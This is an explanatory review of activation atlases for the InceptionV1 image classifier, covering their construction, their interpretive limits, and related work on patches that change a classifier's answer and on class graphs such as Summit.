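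Later work on language models provides some evidence that stretched activation spaces are harder to interpret. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) whitened the activations of two small language models before training sparse autoencoders on them. In a simulation with two known features, the sparsest solutions matched the true features only after whitening. On the real models, whitening raised the accuracy of identifying a concept from a single learned feature from about 76% to 81%, but the autoencoders reproduced the original activations slightly less well. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that this loss may come from giving every direction equal weight, including directions that contain only noise. The same could happen in an atlas. Their experiments don't involve optimized pictures, so they don't explain the effect that Carter's team saw.

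### Class labels

Each cell is also labeled with the class it supports most. Carter and colleagues computed each sampled activation's attribution to all 1,000 classes, using activation times gradient, then averaged the results within each cell. Suppose a cell has two activations. If one adds 3 to "starfish" and nothing to "lakeside", and the other adds 1 to "starfish" and 2 to "lakeside", the averages are 2 and 1, so the label is "starfish".

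The label therefore describes what this kind of activation tends to support across many images. In early layers, the averages are very small and the top class is close to arbitrary, because a texture alone is weak evidence for any class. Even in mixed4c, the labels in some areas are fairly chaotic. A label also names only the top class, though the cell may support dozens of others almost as much.

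### A tour of mixed4c

Mixed4c is about halfway through the network, and its atlas has recognizable regions. The top left looks like animal heads, with a mixture of eyes, fur and noses that could belong to many mammals. Below them come different kinds of fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet standing on various surfaces. Further down, the animals disappear and only the ground remains. The labels there include "sandbar" and things found on the ground, such as "doormat" and "ant".

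The sandy and rocky ground gives way to beaches and then to open water, seen from above and below the surface. Many of the labels in this region are sea animals, although no animals appear in the pictures. The same kinds of activations that support "seashore" also support "starfish" and "sea lion". The layer does not clearly separate lakes from oceans, since "lakeside" and "hippopotamus" are mixed in with "starfish" and "stingray".

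The other side of the map shows many kinds of text, which would help the network recognize a menu, a website or a book jacket. People appear above the text. Few ImageNet classes are about people, but many of the photographs include them, so the labels name what they use, wear or do, such as "hammer", "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball". The skin color in these pictures is very uniform, which Carter's team suspected reflected the training photographs. Round food and fruit, arranged mostly by color, lie between the people and the animal heads. Plants and buildings also have their own regions.

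The water region suggests that the network uses the background as evidence for an animal. A catalog of single neurons could include a picture of a water detector, but the picture would not show that the detector supports the label "hippopotamus".

In *Experimental Observations of the Topology of Convolutional Neural Network Activations*, Purvine, Brown and colleagues (2022) found related evidence in ResNet-18, another convolutional network, which they trained on small photographs in ten classes. From each of 50,000 photographs they took the activation at the position that covered the most background, then grouped similar activations into clusters. In the last two convolutional layers, the clusters clearly separated the classes, so background positions carry information about the object. That information may not come from the background itself, since a position so late in the network depends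 on a large part of the image and may take in some of the object.

Carter and colleagues also traced curved paths across the map along which the pictures change gradually. One path through the fruit seems to follow the size and number of fruits, and another leads from a single person to a crowd. A path through the ground region goes from water to beach to rocky cliffs. Along a path through the plant region, the foliage becomes increasingly blurred. The network could use this blur to estimate an object's size, because close-up photographs of insects tend to have blurrier backgrounds than photographs of monkeys.

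Carter and colleagues drew these paths on the finished map. The paths are smooth on the plane, but the team noted that it did not know how they run through the original 512 dimensions. A sequence of pictures from one person to a crowd doesn't establish that the layer has a direction for the number of people, and nobody moved an activation along such a direction to see whether the network's answers changed accordingly.

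### How the maps change from layer to layer

The team made atlases of other layers in the same way. In general, early layers such as mixed3b contain textures and simple patterns, middle layers contain things that many classes share, such as eyes and leaves, and the last layers come closer to the classes themselves.

Carter's shorter announcement of the work follows "cabbage" through three layers. In mixed3b, the cells that support it are unspecific. In mixed4c, they clearly resemble leaves, but the leaves could belong to any plant. In mixed5b, the leaves curve into balls and look like cabbages. This change happens partly because each position in a later layer covers more of the image and can respond to the whole cabbage instead of a patch of leaf.

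New combinations also appear. In mixed4c, sand and water are in separate places on the map, and both strongly support "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single cell shows them together. The larger view may again explain much of this, because a position that covers a small area will often contain only one of the two.

The largest change is in the animals. The atlas of mixed4a has a vague area of mammal-like pictures. In mixed4b, animals and people are separate, with some fruit and other food between them. By mixed4c these areas have divided into what Carter's team called "peninsulas", small regions that stick out from the rest of the map, and the specialization continues through mixed4d and mixed4e. Similarly, mixed4b contains general detectors for text and patterns, while mixed5a distinguishes menus from crossword puzzles and rulers. Fabrics with similar textures lie together in the early layers, and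 specific types of clothing appear later.

UMAP arranges each layer separately, so these comparisons depend on a person matching the regions by eye. The pictures are good evidence that later layers respond to more specific things. The peninsulas are weaker evidence, because algorithms like UMAP can make groups look more separate than they are.

### Fireboats and streetcars

The atlas can also show which of a layer's activations support a particular class. Carter and colleagues took the atlas of mixed5b and made each picture more opaque the more its activations contributed to "fireboat", a boat with pumps and water cannons for fighting fires. Pictures whose activations contributed little, or counted against the class, disappeared.

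When they did the same for mixed4d, three modules earlier, the support for "fireboat" came instead from several separate areas of the map, which showed windows, cranes and water. No single area looked like a fireboat, so the network appears to recognize the parts first and combine them in later layers.

The area with windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the team compared the two classes. Windows are evidence for both, but a streetcar usually has buildings behind it, whereas a fireboat is surrounded by water. The same window detectors can therefore serve both classes, with the surroundings distinguishing them.

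Carter and colleagues said they had cherry-picked the details in this comparison to keep it short, and they left out negative attributions. That omission could matter for two similar classes, because the best evidence for one may be evidence against the other.

The plus signs in their summary also need caution, because attribution at mixed4d is only a linear approximation. Suppose the network raised the "fireboat" logit only when it detected both a crane and water. Each would have positive attribution, and the map would look the same as if each were separate evidence. The atlas shows which parts are associated with the class in this layer, but not how later layers combine them.

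### What the team saw and what it tested

Nearly everything in the tour, the comparison of layers and the fireboat example is based on observation. The researchers looked at pictures, recognized things in them, and compared them with approximate labels. They could have tested the fireboat example by removing the "water" direction from mixed4d's activations on photographs of fireboats and measuring how far the fireboat logit fell, much as Hilton's team later did with buzzsaws. They did test some ideas from single-class atlases by pasting small pictures into photographs and recording whether the network's answer changed.

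OpenAI wrote at the time that the atlases had "worked better than we anticipated" and strongly suggested that people can find meaning in a network's activations. This seems fair as a claim about what the pictures look like. Large parts of the map are recognizable and sensibly arranged, even though UMAP had no information about what the activations meant. But the researchers were the only judges, and they knew the network well. Carter told VentureBeat that the atlases revealed a lot of structure that researchers more or less knew was there and made it visible to the average person. It is useful for a new method to confirm what people expected, but people also recognize expected things more easily in an ambiguous picture.

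The notebook can make several attempts at each picture and keep the one with the best score, but the atlas doesn't show how close that picture came to its target, so a reader can't tell a faithful picture from a failed one. One simple check is to run the finished pictures back through the network. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) does this in a related map of the different ways images excite or inhibit one feature, where the color of each picture's border shows how strongly the feature responds to it.

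### What the sample leaves out

An atlas can show only the activations in its sample. Carter and colleagues therefore said that the images should come from the kind of data the reader is interested in, so they used the training set to study what the network had learned. They also said that the sample must be large enough to cover the layer's whole range of activations. They generally used a million but found that 100,000 were often sufficient.

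Purvine and colleagues compared two samples more directly by clustering one random activation per photograph, then all the activations from every photograph, for several layers of ResNet-18. Both versions branched similarly, and in the last layer both had a mixed center with branches for separate classes. They compared the overall shapes by eye, so the result supports using one activation per image to study common patterns.

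Rare patterns are more of a problem. If an object covers 4 of the 196 positions in mixed4c, a random position will land on it in about one in 49 of the photographs that contain it. If 1,000 of the million photographs contain the object, the sample will have about 20 activations from it. These may fall in a cell with hundreds of others and have almost no effect on the average. In the notebook's smaller sample, a pattern that occurs at one position in 10,000 would produce about ten activations. Even if they had a cell to themselves, it would remain blank, because the program skips cells with ten or fewer. An atlas is therefore a good way to find out what a layer usually does, but the layer may also respond to things that don't appear in the atlas.

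### Averages that no image produced

Averaging removes details that belong to one photograph and keeps what the activations in a cell have in common. This works well if the activations are similar, but if they aren't, the average can be unlike any of them. Suppose half the activations in a cell are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). No image in the cell excited both channels, but the average is (0.5, 0.5), so the program will try to draw a picture that excites both equally. If one channel detects fur and the other detects grass, the reader may see furry grass and conclude that the layer represents it.

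An average activation may describe a combination of neuron responses that is only unusual, or one that is almost impossible for an image to produce. Hamblin and colleagues tested which combinations of two InceptionV1 neurons an image can produce. For each pair, they set 60 target directions, covering every mix of high and low activation, and optimized an image toward each direction five times. In one early layer, the two neurons whose responses were most strongly opposed detected stripes in opposite orientations. Photographs rarely excited both, and optimization had great difficulty producing an image that did. Other pairs also rarely fired together in photographs, but optimization could excite both neurons without this difficulty.

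The angle between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 90 degrees, so UMAP should normally keep them apart. Most cells probably contain activations more alike than these two. The risk is greatest where a cell crosses the boundary between two regions, or where UMAP has put dissimilar activations together because the plane has no better place for them.

The length of the average would give some indication of how much the activations in a cell differ. In the example, each activation has a length of 1, but their average has a length of only 0.71 because they point in different directions. If they all pointed the same way, their average would also have a length of 1. The atlas shows a picture, a label and sometimes the number of activations, so readers can't tell how much the activations in a cell differ. The label, like the picture, is based on an average that can hide these differences. If half of the activations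 in a cell add 4 to a class and the other half subtract 4, the average attribution is zero, and the cell seems unrelated to the class.

### Grid size and layout settings

The grid size is somewhat arbitrary, like the width of the bars in a histogram. Large cells average away small features, but small cells contain fewer activations, so their averages are less reliable. With 100,000 activations, a 20 by 20 grid has an average of 250 per cell, while a 100 by 100 grid has only ten, which is the notebook's limit for leaving a cell blank.

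In some of their examples, Carter and colleagues dealt with this by tying the grid to the zoom level. A reader first sees large cells, then zooms in to see smaller ones with new averages and new pictures. If a picture in a large cell blends two things, they may separate at the next level. This is a good practical solution, although it can only separate activations that UMAP has put in different places.

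Carter's team acknowledged that the layout can be very sensitive to the algorithm's settings and that UMAP and t-SNE, both reasonable choices, could produce different maps. The notebook also doesn't set UMAP's random seed, so running it twice may give different layouts.

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, showed that one setting can create false structure in a t-SNE map. They drew 500 points from two overlapping clouds and mapped them using two values of the setting that controls how many neighbors t-SNE considers for each point. With the low value, the map broke into many small clusters that did not exist in the data. Points from the overlap also moved toward one cloud or the other, making the clouds look more distinct than they were. Liu and colleagues found similar problems in related algorithms. Some of the atlas's peninsulas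 could also be artifacts of the settings, so a reader who wants to rely on one should check that it still appears when the settings change.

Small changes in the data can also change the layout. In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) repeatedly added a little noise to 2,000 points from a sheet rolled up like a Swiss roll. In the UMAP layouts, a narrow bridge between two parts of the sheet broke, and other regions changed from run to run. UMAP was more sensitive to noise on these data than the three other methods tested, including t-SNE. A smooth path across an atlas seems to show the same kind of continuous structure as the sheet, so the paths are probably less dependable than the regions. However, Hasan and colleagues did not test activation atlases, and a map of a million activations may be more stable than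 one of 2,000 points.

### Why the team didn't use clustering

A clustering algorithm looks like a better way to form the cells. The best-known one, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centers, assigns every activation to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its activations, and repeats the last two steps. It works in the original 512-dimensional space, so the activations in a cluster are close to each other there, while activations in the same square of a flat map may not be.

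Carter and colleagues tried grouping the activations with k-means, a variant of k-means that compares angles, and DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions. They found the resulting images subjectively worse and less interpretable than those from the grid. They also preferred the grid because it can be divided into smaller and smaller cells while everything stays in the same place, which lets the reader zoom. With k-means, asking for more clusters could regroup the activations entirely.

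The practical reason is convincing, but the comparison of the pictures is weak evidence. The team reported no measurements, did not explain the difference, and called the trade-off between the methods an open question. Klindt's team later got good results from cluster centers in ResNet50, but compared them with single neurons, not with atlas cells. *TopoAct* (2019) groups activations in the original space before drawing their averages, while *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) still averages them cell by cell on a flat map.

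## Comparing classes, and the image patches that changed the answer

The fireboat map kept every cell of the full atlas in place and faded those that contributed little to the class. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues also tried removing the activations that contributed little and arranging the rest in a new layout. They called the result a class activation atlas. They then put two similar classes on one map to see how the network distinguishes them. Those comparisons led them to small pictures that could change the network's answer when placed in the corner of a photograph.

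### Atlases of a single class

The class atlas for "snorkel" shows ocean, underwater scenes and colorful masks. Carter's shorter announcement includes atlases for "red fox", "ibex" and "artichoke". The red fox atlas shows pointy ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and wooded or snowy backgrounds. The ibex atlas shows horns and brown fur but also rocky hillsides, and the artichoke atlas includes purple flowers, presumably the plant's blossoms.

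The program needs a rule for which activations belong to a class, and Carter's team used two. The rank filter keeps an activation if the chosen class is the one it supports most. The magnitude filter keeps it if its attribution to the chosen class is large, even if it supports some other class more. With invented numbers for "snorkel" and a magnitude threshold of 1, the filters could work like this:

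| Activation | Attribution to "snorkel" | Highest attribution to another class | Rank filter | Magnitude filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue water | 0.4 | 0.3 | Keeps | Drops |
| Fish | 2 | 3 | Drops | Keeps |
| Diving mask | 4 | 1 | Keeps | Keeps |

The rank filter is good at finding backgrounds, which often support a class weakly but support no other class more. The magnitude filter finds things like fish, which appear with snorkelers but have classes of their own. The team used the magnitude filter to compare classes, because a rank filter would have hidden their most famous discovery, a baseball among the evidence for sharks.

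For these smaller maps, t-SNE generally gave better results than UMAP. Carter's team suspected that this was because the filtered data are much sparser.

### Setting two classes apart

To compare two classes, the team plotted each activation's difference in attribution between them horizontally and used t-SNE to place similar activations near each other vertically. The horizontal axis therefore has a meaning of its own, unlike either axis of a full atlas. Pictures at the left edge show activations that contribute more to one class, those at the right edge show activations that contribute more to the other, and those in the middle show activations that contribute about equally to both.

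Take a toy layer with two channels and an activation of (2, 1) at one position. Suppose that the gradient of the "snorkel" logit there is (0.5, −1) and the gradient of the "scuba diver" logit is (1, 0.5). The attributions are

snorkel: 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−1) = 0

scuba diver: 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5

The difference is 2.5, so this activation goes on the "scuba diver" side. The attribution for "snorkel" is zero because one channel adds 1 and another subtracts 1. An activation of (5, 0) would have attributions of 2.5 and 5, which puts it at the same horizontal position even though it excites only one of the channels. The vertical axis can separate the two activations.

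The boundary between two classes is where their logits are equal. At mixed5b, where attribution is exact, so is the plot's relation to that boundary. The gradient for a class is the same at every position of every image, and

logit(scuba diver) − logit(snorkel) = k + sum of the 49 differences in attribution

where k is a constant that depends only on the two classes. Suppose that k and the other 48 positions together favor "snorkel" by 2. The activation in the example then tips the balance to "scuba diver" by 0.5. If they favored "snorkel" by 4, it would still be ahead by 1.5.

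A picture far to the right is strong evidence for one class over the other, but it doesn't determine how the network classifies an image that contains it. The plot also leaves out the other 998 classes, any of which could have a higher logit than both.

At earlier layers, where attribution is only approximate, the gradient varies from image to image. In another photograph, the "snorkel" gradient might be (1.5, −0.5), and the same activation would then support both classes equally, by 2.5. The approximation works best for small changes, but pasting a picture into a photograph makes a large change. Even at mixed5b, a pasted picture covers some of the original evidence and alters the activations around it. The plot can suggest a patch, but testing it requires running the altered photograph through the network.

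### An air tank, a baseball and some noodles

In the first comparison, Carter's team saw bird-like creatures and clear tubes on the "snorkel" side, and shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic on the "scuba diver" side. The metallic shape also strongly supported "steam locomotive". When they pasted a picture resembling it into a photograph of a snorkeler, the network's answer changed to "scuba diver". They explained that the network uses its locomotive detectors to recognize a diver's air tank.

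The plot comparing "grey whale" and "great white shark" contained what looked like a baseball. The team concluded that one detector responds both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. In the mixed5b atlas for "great white shark", the corresponding activations support the classes for many kinds of ball, "baseball" most strongly. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top answer to "great white shark". When the ball was made larger, the answer became "baseball". Presumably a small ball excites little besides the shared detector, while a large one also excites whatever else the network uses to recognize baseballs.

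Some differences between "frying pan" and "wok" were predictable. OpenAI describes the frying pans as more squarish and the woks as rounder and deeper. But the "wok" side also had noodles, which strongly supported "carbonara". Noodles pasted into a photograph of a frying pan lowered its original score less than the other patches did in their photographs. That fits the plot, where the noodles were closer to the center, though it is only one example.

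### Shared detectors and correlations in the data

The baseball and the noodles seem to reveal different kinds of mistake. Sharks and baseballs are unlikely to appear in the same photographs, but the network seems to use one detector for both because they look alike in one respect. The team called such features "multi-use". Noodles don't look like a wok, but Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set had more photographs of woks with noodles than of frying pans with noodles. If so, the network learned something that is true of its data but irrelevant to what a wok is.

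The difference affects how to fix the mistake. More photographs of noodles in frying pans should weaken the link between noodles and woks, which any classifier trained on the original photographs might have learned. A shared detector may be peculiar to one network, and it isn't obvious which photographs would make the network split it in two. OpenAI was particularly interested in the noodles because errors related to fairness and bias similarly involve a network relying on something that correlates with the right answer but doesn't cause it.

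The plots don't show which of these explanations is right. The labels don't either, because in all three cases the suspicious picture strongly supported a third class ("steam locomotive", "baseball" or "carbonara"). The team could have checked directly by counting how often noodles appear with each kind of pan in the training photographs, but they offered the explanation only as a suspicion.

### How often the patches worked

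A single photograph might be a lucky choice, so the team ran a larger test. For each comparison, they took ten patches, including the one from the demonstration, and pasted them into 1,000 ImageNet training images of the original class. The patches changed the answer to the target class for about 2 in 5 images. When the team chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size, the rate rose to about 1 in 2.

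That is a small gain from choosing the best of four corners. If a patch had an independent 40% chance of success in each corner, at least one of the four would work 87% of the time. Success must therefore have depended mainly on the patch and the photograph, and less on position.

OpenAI also reports that the noodles fooled the network 45% of the time, and that some patches that exploited shared detectors succeeded as often as 93% of the time. These figures describe individual patches, whereas the overall rate of 2 in 5 is an average, so if some patches reach 93%, many others must be well below 40%. OpenAI doesn't say whether its figures allow a choice of corner and size, so it is hard to tell whether the noodles did slightly better or slightly worse than average.

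A patch might also change the answer by covering up the whale. To check this, the team compared every patch with a patch of random noise. This control is sensible, but it is weak support for the claim that the stitching matters, because a photograph of any real object differs from noise in many ways. A stricter test would also paste in other balls, or other objects with red and white on them. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) describes controls closer to this. It tests what single channels of ResNet-50 respond to by replacing the part of an image that activates a channel most. The replacement comes from the same cluster of similar patches, from a different cluster, or from an unrelated neuron. Two other controls put the matching patch in a random place or alter some other part of the image. The paper measures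 the change in the channel's activation rather than in the network's answer, but the same controls would suit the baseball test.

Carter and colleagues acknowledged that they had tried the patches on only one network, that not every comparison of classes revealed any, and that some pictures on the plots had no effect when turned into patches. Adversarial patches, which a program optimizes pixel by pixel to fool a network, were far more reliable. The researchers were interested in their own patches because people had designed them from an understanding of the network. They expected some other method to be better for finding such patches systematically, although the atlas had revealed these "before we knew to look for them".

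### Patches from descriptions of single neurons

Other researchers soon found similar patches without an atlas. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) started from single neurons in a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of scenes. Like Bau's team, they compared each neuron's strongest responses with image regions that people had outlined and labeled, but they let a description combine up to ten labels with AND, OR and NOT. Neuron 106 appears to detect bullrings when described with one label, but the ten-label description shows that it detects sports fields in general, except football fields. The longer descriptions raised the average overlap with the neurons' responses from 0.059 to 0.099, which still leaves most of the behavior unexplained. In a random sample of 128 neurons, 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

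Mu and Andreas worked on the last convolutional layer, where the weight between a neuron and a class shows how much the neuron supports that class. They looked for neurons with a large weight and an odd description. One neuron that supports "clean room" also detects ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's answer to "clean room". Another neuron supports "swimming hole" and responds to water that isn't blue. When they colored the water blue, the answer changed to "grotto".

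Mu and Andreas then ran the edited images through three other networks trained on the same photographs. The blue water often changed the answer in these networks too, but the igloo did not, so they attributed the grotto mistake to the data and the igloo mistake to ResNet-18 itself. This test separates the two kinds of error better than looking at a plot does, but it isn't conclusive. Several networks could learn the same detector because the two things really do look alike.

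Their evidence is individual images and some checks on size and position, so there is no success rate to compare with the atlas team's. If the pasted picture was too small, the network usually kept the original class. Above that size, the igloo worked quite reliably, and a patch that turned a street into "fire escape" worked less reliably. The descriptions are also limited to concepts that someone labeled. One neuron that seemed to detect vertical rails was described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" because the dataset had no label for rails.

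### Letting optimization suggest the patch

In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) took account of the photographs that would receive the patch, which a neuron's description and a single-class atlas do not. They adjusted the inner activations of an image generator, a network that produces realistic pictures, until its output, pasted into photographs of one class, made ResNet50 choose another. The generator produces objects and textures instead of pixel noise, so a person can often see what the patch contains.

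The patches that changed the network's answer from bee to fly had colored circles on them, so the team guessed that a traffic light might work too. When they pasted a photograph of one into an image that the network had classified as a bee with 55% confidence, it classified the image as a fly with 97% confidence. The patches that changed the answer from traffic light to fly looked different, which suggests that the original class matters.

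They also tried a method based on feature visualization and inspired by the atlas article, but it suggested nothing useful for turning Indian elephants into African elephants. This is weak evidence against the atlas because the test covered only one pair of classes, the method they tried only resembled Carter's, and they had a rival method of their own.

They also shrank photographs of a randomly chosen target class to a sixteenth of the image's area and pasted them into unrelated images. The network's average confidence in the target class was only 0.24%. Since even a picture of the target had so little effect when it was small and the classes were unrelated, Carter's atlas patches probably owed much of their success to the similarity of the paired classes. A small change is enough to make the network classify a whale as a shark.

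### Automating the search

These methods all needed a person to look at pictures, guess and try again. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automated the search with a program called SNAFUE. The program first makes synthetic patches with an image generator. It runs them and 265,457 natural pictures through the network, a ResNet18, and records the activations just before the final weighted sums. It selects the 300 natural pictures whose activations are closest in direction to those of the synthetic patches, leaving out any picture for which the target class is among the network's ten highest-scoring classes. It then pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs at random positions and keeps the ten that most raise the network's confidence in the target class.

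The team knew of nine earlier attacks of this kind on ImageNet networks, three of them from the atlas article, and SNAFUE found working patches for all nine. In most cases the patches resembled those people had found, and some were new. The atlas article's discoveries were real enough for an unrelated method to find them again in a different network, but that method was automated and did not need an atlas.

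They then tested SNAFUE on all 1,000 classes, trying to make the network mistake each class for each of the five it was most often confused with. They also tried to make it mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten things found in traffic, because clothing is usually worn by a person and a car that fails to recognize a pedestrian is dangerous. To calculate the success rate, they subtracted the share of images that the network already assigned to the target class without a patch.

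| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches with a success rate of at least 50% | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| Pairs with a patch that fooled the network on at least one image | 4,999 | 87 |

If we count only the best patch for each similar pair, about 19% succeeded at least half the time. As a control, the team cut pieces from the middle of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same way, and 10.4% of these reached that level. SNAFUE's patches, which aren't supposed to look like the target, did less well than pieces of the target itself, but not by a huge margin. The atlas patches look much stronger at 2 in 5, but that figure comes from a few hand-picked comparisons, whereas SNAFUE went through every class.

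Both kinds of mistake appeared again. Patches showing cats changed the network's answer from envelope to carton, and patches showing young children changed it from bicycle built for two to tricycle. Casper and colleagues attributed these mistakes to biases in the photographs, which makes sense if cats often sit in boxes. They attributed others to the network's own representations, such as when black and white birds changed the answer to killer whale, or red and orange cars changed it to fiddler crab. As with the noodles, these explanations are plausible readings of the pictures, not results of a separate test.

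A person still has to work out what a set of ten patches has in common, and sometimes can't. The patches for one pair of dog breeds contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nothing showed which of these mattered. The filter also missed some patches it should have removed, such as pictures of African elephants that made the network classify hippopotamuses as Indian elephants. SNAFUE also can't find a feature that is missing from its collection of pictures.

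### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows how many natural mistakes there are to find in a network. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by planting 12 mistakes of their own in a ResNet50. These planted mistakes, called trojans, link a trigger to a wrong class. Some triggers were patches, such as a smiley face that made the network classify an image as "bullfrog", some were styles that changed the texture of the whole image, and others were ordinary objects. For example, the team relabeled training photographs that happened to contain a fork as "cicada", and the network learned to make the same mistake in about 31% of new images with forks.

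A thousand people then tried to identify the triggers. Each saw ten pictures per trojan and chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. For each of the nine methods, 100 people saw only that method's pictures, and another 100 people saw pictures from all nine. No single method helped people choose correctly more than 50% of the time. SNAFUE and patches from image generators were among the best, and no method worked for triggers that were styles.

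One of the benchmark's results is relevant to activation atlases, although the benchmark did not include them. Drawing the ten inner neurons that contributed most to the target class was less helpful than drawing the class's own output neuron. Casper and colleagues thought that networks usually recognize something through a pattern across many neurons, and that pictures of several neurons also introduce irrelevant features. The same reasoning led Carter's team to draw combinations of neurons. It is not known whether an atlas would have done better.

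The paper also argues that dataset-based methods can reveal only features that the dataset contains. This is true of atlases, though it is less of a problem than it sounds. An atlas of ordinary photographs would miss the smiley face, but many ordinary photographs contain forks, so a class atlas for "cicada" might well show forks, just as the one for "great white shark" showed a baseball.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a later contest, based on the same network, in which other teams improved on these results. One entry beat the previous best score of 49%, and two entries named all four triggers that the organizers had kept secret (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). SNAFUE found only the spoon. Styles remained very hard to find. Both entries that named all four secret triggers compared the tampered network with a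 clean one. This works for trojans, but not for a natural flaw like InceptionV1's confusion of baseballs with sharks, because there is no version of the network without that flaw to compare it with.

### Recent methods

Later work has extended the search from patches to whole images. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, studied a network trained to match pictures with captions. They described each neuron with a short list of words, then picked the neurons that did most to separate two classes. If a neuron that supports "dog" also has "elephant" on its list, adding an elephant to a picture of a cat might push the network toward classifying it as a dog. A language model wrote descriptions of scenes that included the correct object and things from these lists, and an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures.

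Across five pairs of classes, between 5% and 23% of the generated images fooled the network. When the neurons were chosen at random, the rate was never much above 1%. The method worked best at getting the network to mistake dogs for deer, and for birds and frogs it did only slightly better than using words related to the wrong class. These rates are far below those of the atlas patches, but the method didn't require a person to notice anything odd in a picture. The researchers did, however, remove images that showed the wrong objects.

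Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for shortcuts without making images. They train a second network to imitate the computations inside a vision transformer, an image network that divides a picture into patches and passes information between them. The second network has a large dictionary of concepts, only a few of which are active at once, and its weights show how strongly each concept feeds into later ones. The method can flag likely shortcuts without human labels by comparing the strength of a connection with how often the two concepts appear together.

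Chen and colleagues also checked that the connections affect the network's answers. For 50 ImageNet classes, they replaced the ten most important concepts with their average values. Accuracy fell from 60% to 22% in the image network of CLIP, the model Gandelsman's team had studied, and from 70% to 44% in an ordinary classifier. Replacing random concepts had little effect. The patches were the only comparable test Carter's team had of the attributions in their plots.

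Some of these mistakes can be found without looking inside the network. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a method for people who have neither the activations nor the training photographs. It searches for descriptions that yield generated images the classifier accepts with high confidence, then examines what those images share. For "baseball player", surroundings common to outdoor sports mattered more than anything specific to baseball, and the classifier confused the class with others such as soccer. This resembles the noodle mistake, where the network relied on a background that tends to appear with the right answer but isn't part of it.

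## Two other summaries of InceptionV1: Summit and TopoAct

Two systems from 2019, Summit and TopoAct, each addressed a fault of the activation atlas on InceptionV1. The atlas does not show links between layers, so Summit connects channels across all nine main layers into one graph per class. The atlas also groups activations after flattening them onto a map, while TopoAct groups a layer's activations before any flattening.

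### How Summit builds a graph for each class

Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) objected in *SUMMIT* that earlier overviews such as the atlas ignored the connections between layers, depended on random samples or needed a lot of computation. Instead of sampling positions, they ran all 1.2 million ImageNet training images through the network. For each image, Summit records each channel's highest activation across all positions. A small object that an atlas would often miss can therefore count as much as a large one.

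Summit then picks out the strongest channels in each image. It divides each channel's maximum by the sum of all the maximums in the layer and keeps channels, strongest first, until their shares add up to 3%. In mixed4c, which has 512 channels, this rule keeps at most about 15, and fewer if some of them fire very strongly. For each class, Summit finally counts the images in which each channel was kept.

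The connections come from the arithmetic of a convolutional layer, where each channel adds up contributions from the channels before it:

Yⱼ = Σᵢ Xᵢ ∗ Kᵢⱼ

Xᵢ is the map of channel i's activations in the earlier layer, Kᵢⱼ is the small grid of weights that connects channel i to channel j, and ∗ means sliding that grid over the map. Summit computes each term of the sum separately and uses its largest value as the influence of channel i on channel j. For every image and every channel j, it keeps the five strongest influences, then counts them by class as before. (Some paths through an InceptionV1 module have two steps. Summit gives these the weight of the weaker step.)

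The result is a graph with a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand connections for each class, which is far too large to read. To shrink it, Summit uses Personalized PageRank, a version of Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. It scores each channel by the share of time a walker would spend there while moving from channel to channel, preferring heavy connections and now and then jumping somewhere else. Summit personalizes the algorithm by making the jumps favor channels with high counts for the class. A channel can therefore score well because it often fires strongly for the class or because important channels lead to it. The calculation takes about 30 seconds per class. Summit then keeps the channels that hold the top 7.5% of the score in each layer and draws each one as a feature visualization.

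The saving in computation is less clear than one would expect from the objection. Summit took just under a day on a machine with eight graphics processors to produce the graphs for all 1,000 classes, while Carter and colleagues report several minutes to several hours for an atlas. But Summit needs only a few minutes on one processor for a single class.

### Hands in the graph for a fish

The graph for "tench", a yellow-brown fish, has no fish or water detectors in its early layers, but many detectors for fingers, hands and people. Detectors for fish and scales first appear in mixed4d, and they respond to a fish's body, not its eyes, face or fins. These detectors, along with a person detector, feed into a channel that seems to respond to hands holding a fish. Hohman's team looked at the training photographs and found that most showed a person holding a tench, presumably after catching it.

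They then looked at "lionfish", because people don't normally hold a fish with venomous spines. Its graph contains no people and few parts of fish. It consists mostly of textures such as stripes and quills until the final layers, where these feed into a detector for orange fish in water.

Li and Scheidegger (2021), in *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour*, found something similar in the same network without using Summit. They arranged whole photographs by their activations and followed them from layer to layer. Photographs of dogs with people started near other photographs of people and gradually moved toward the other dog photographs. Photographs of people holding fish stayed apart from the other fish photographs until the last layer before the probabilities.

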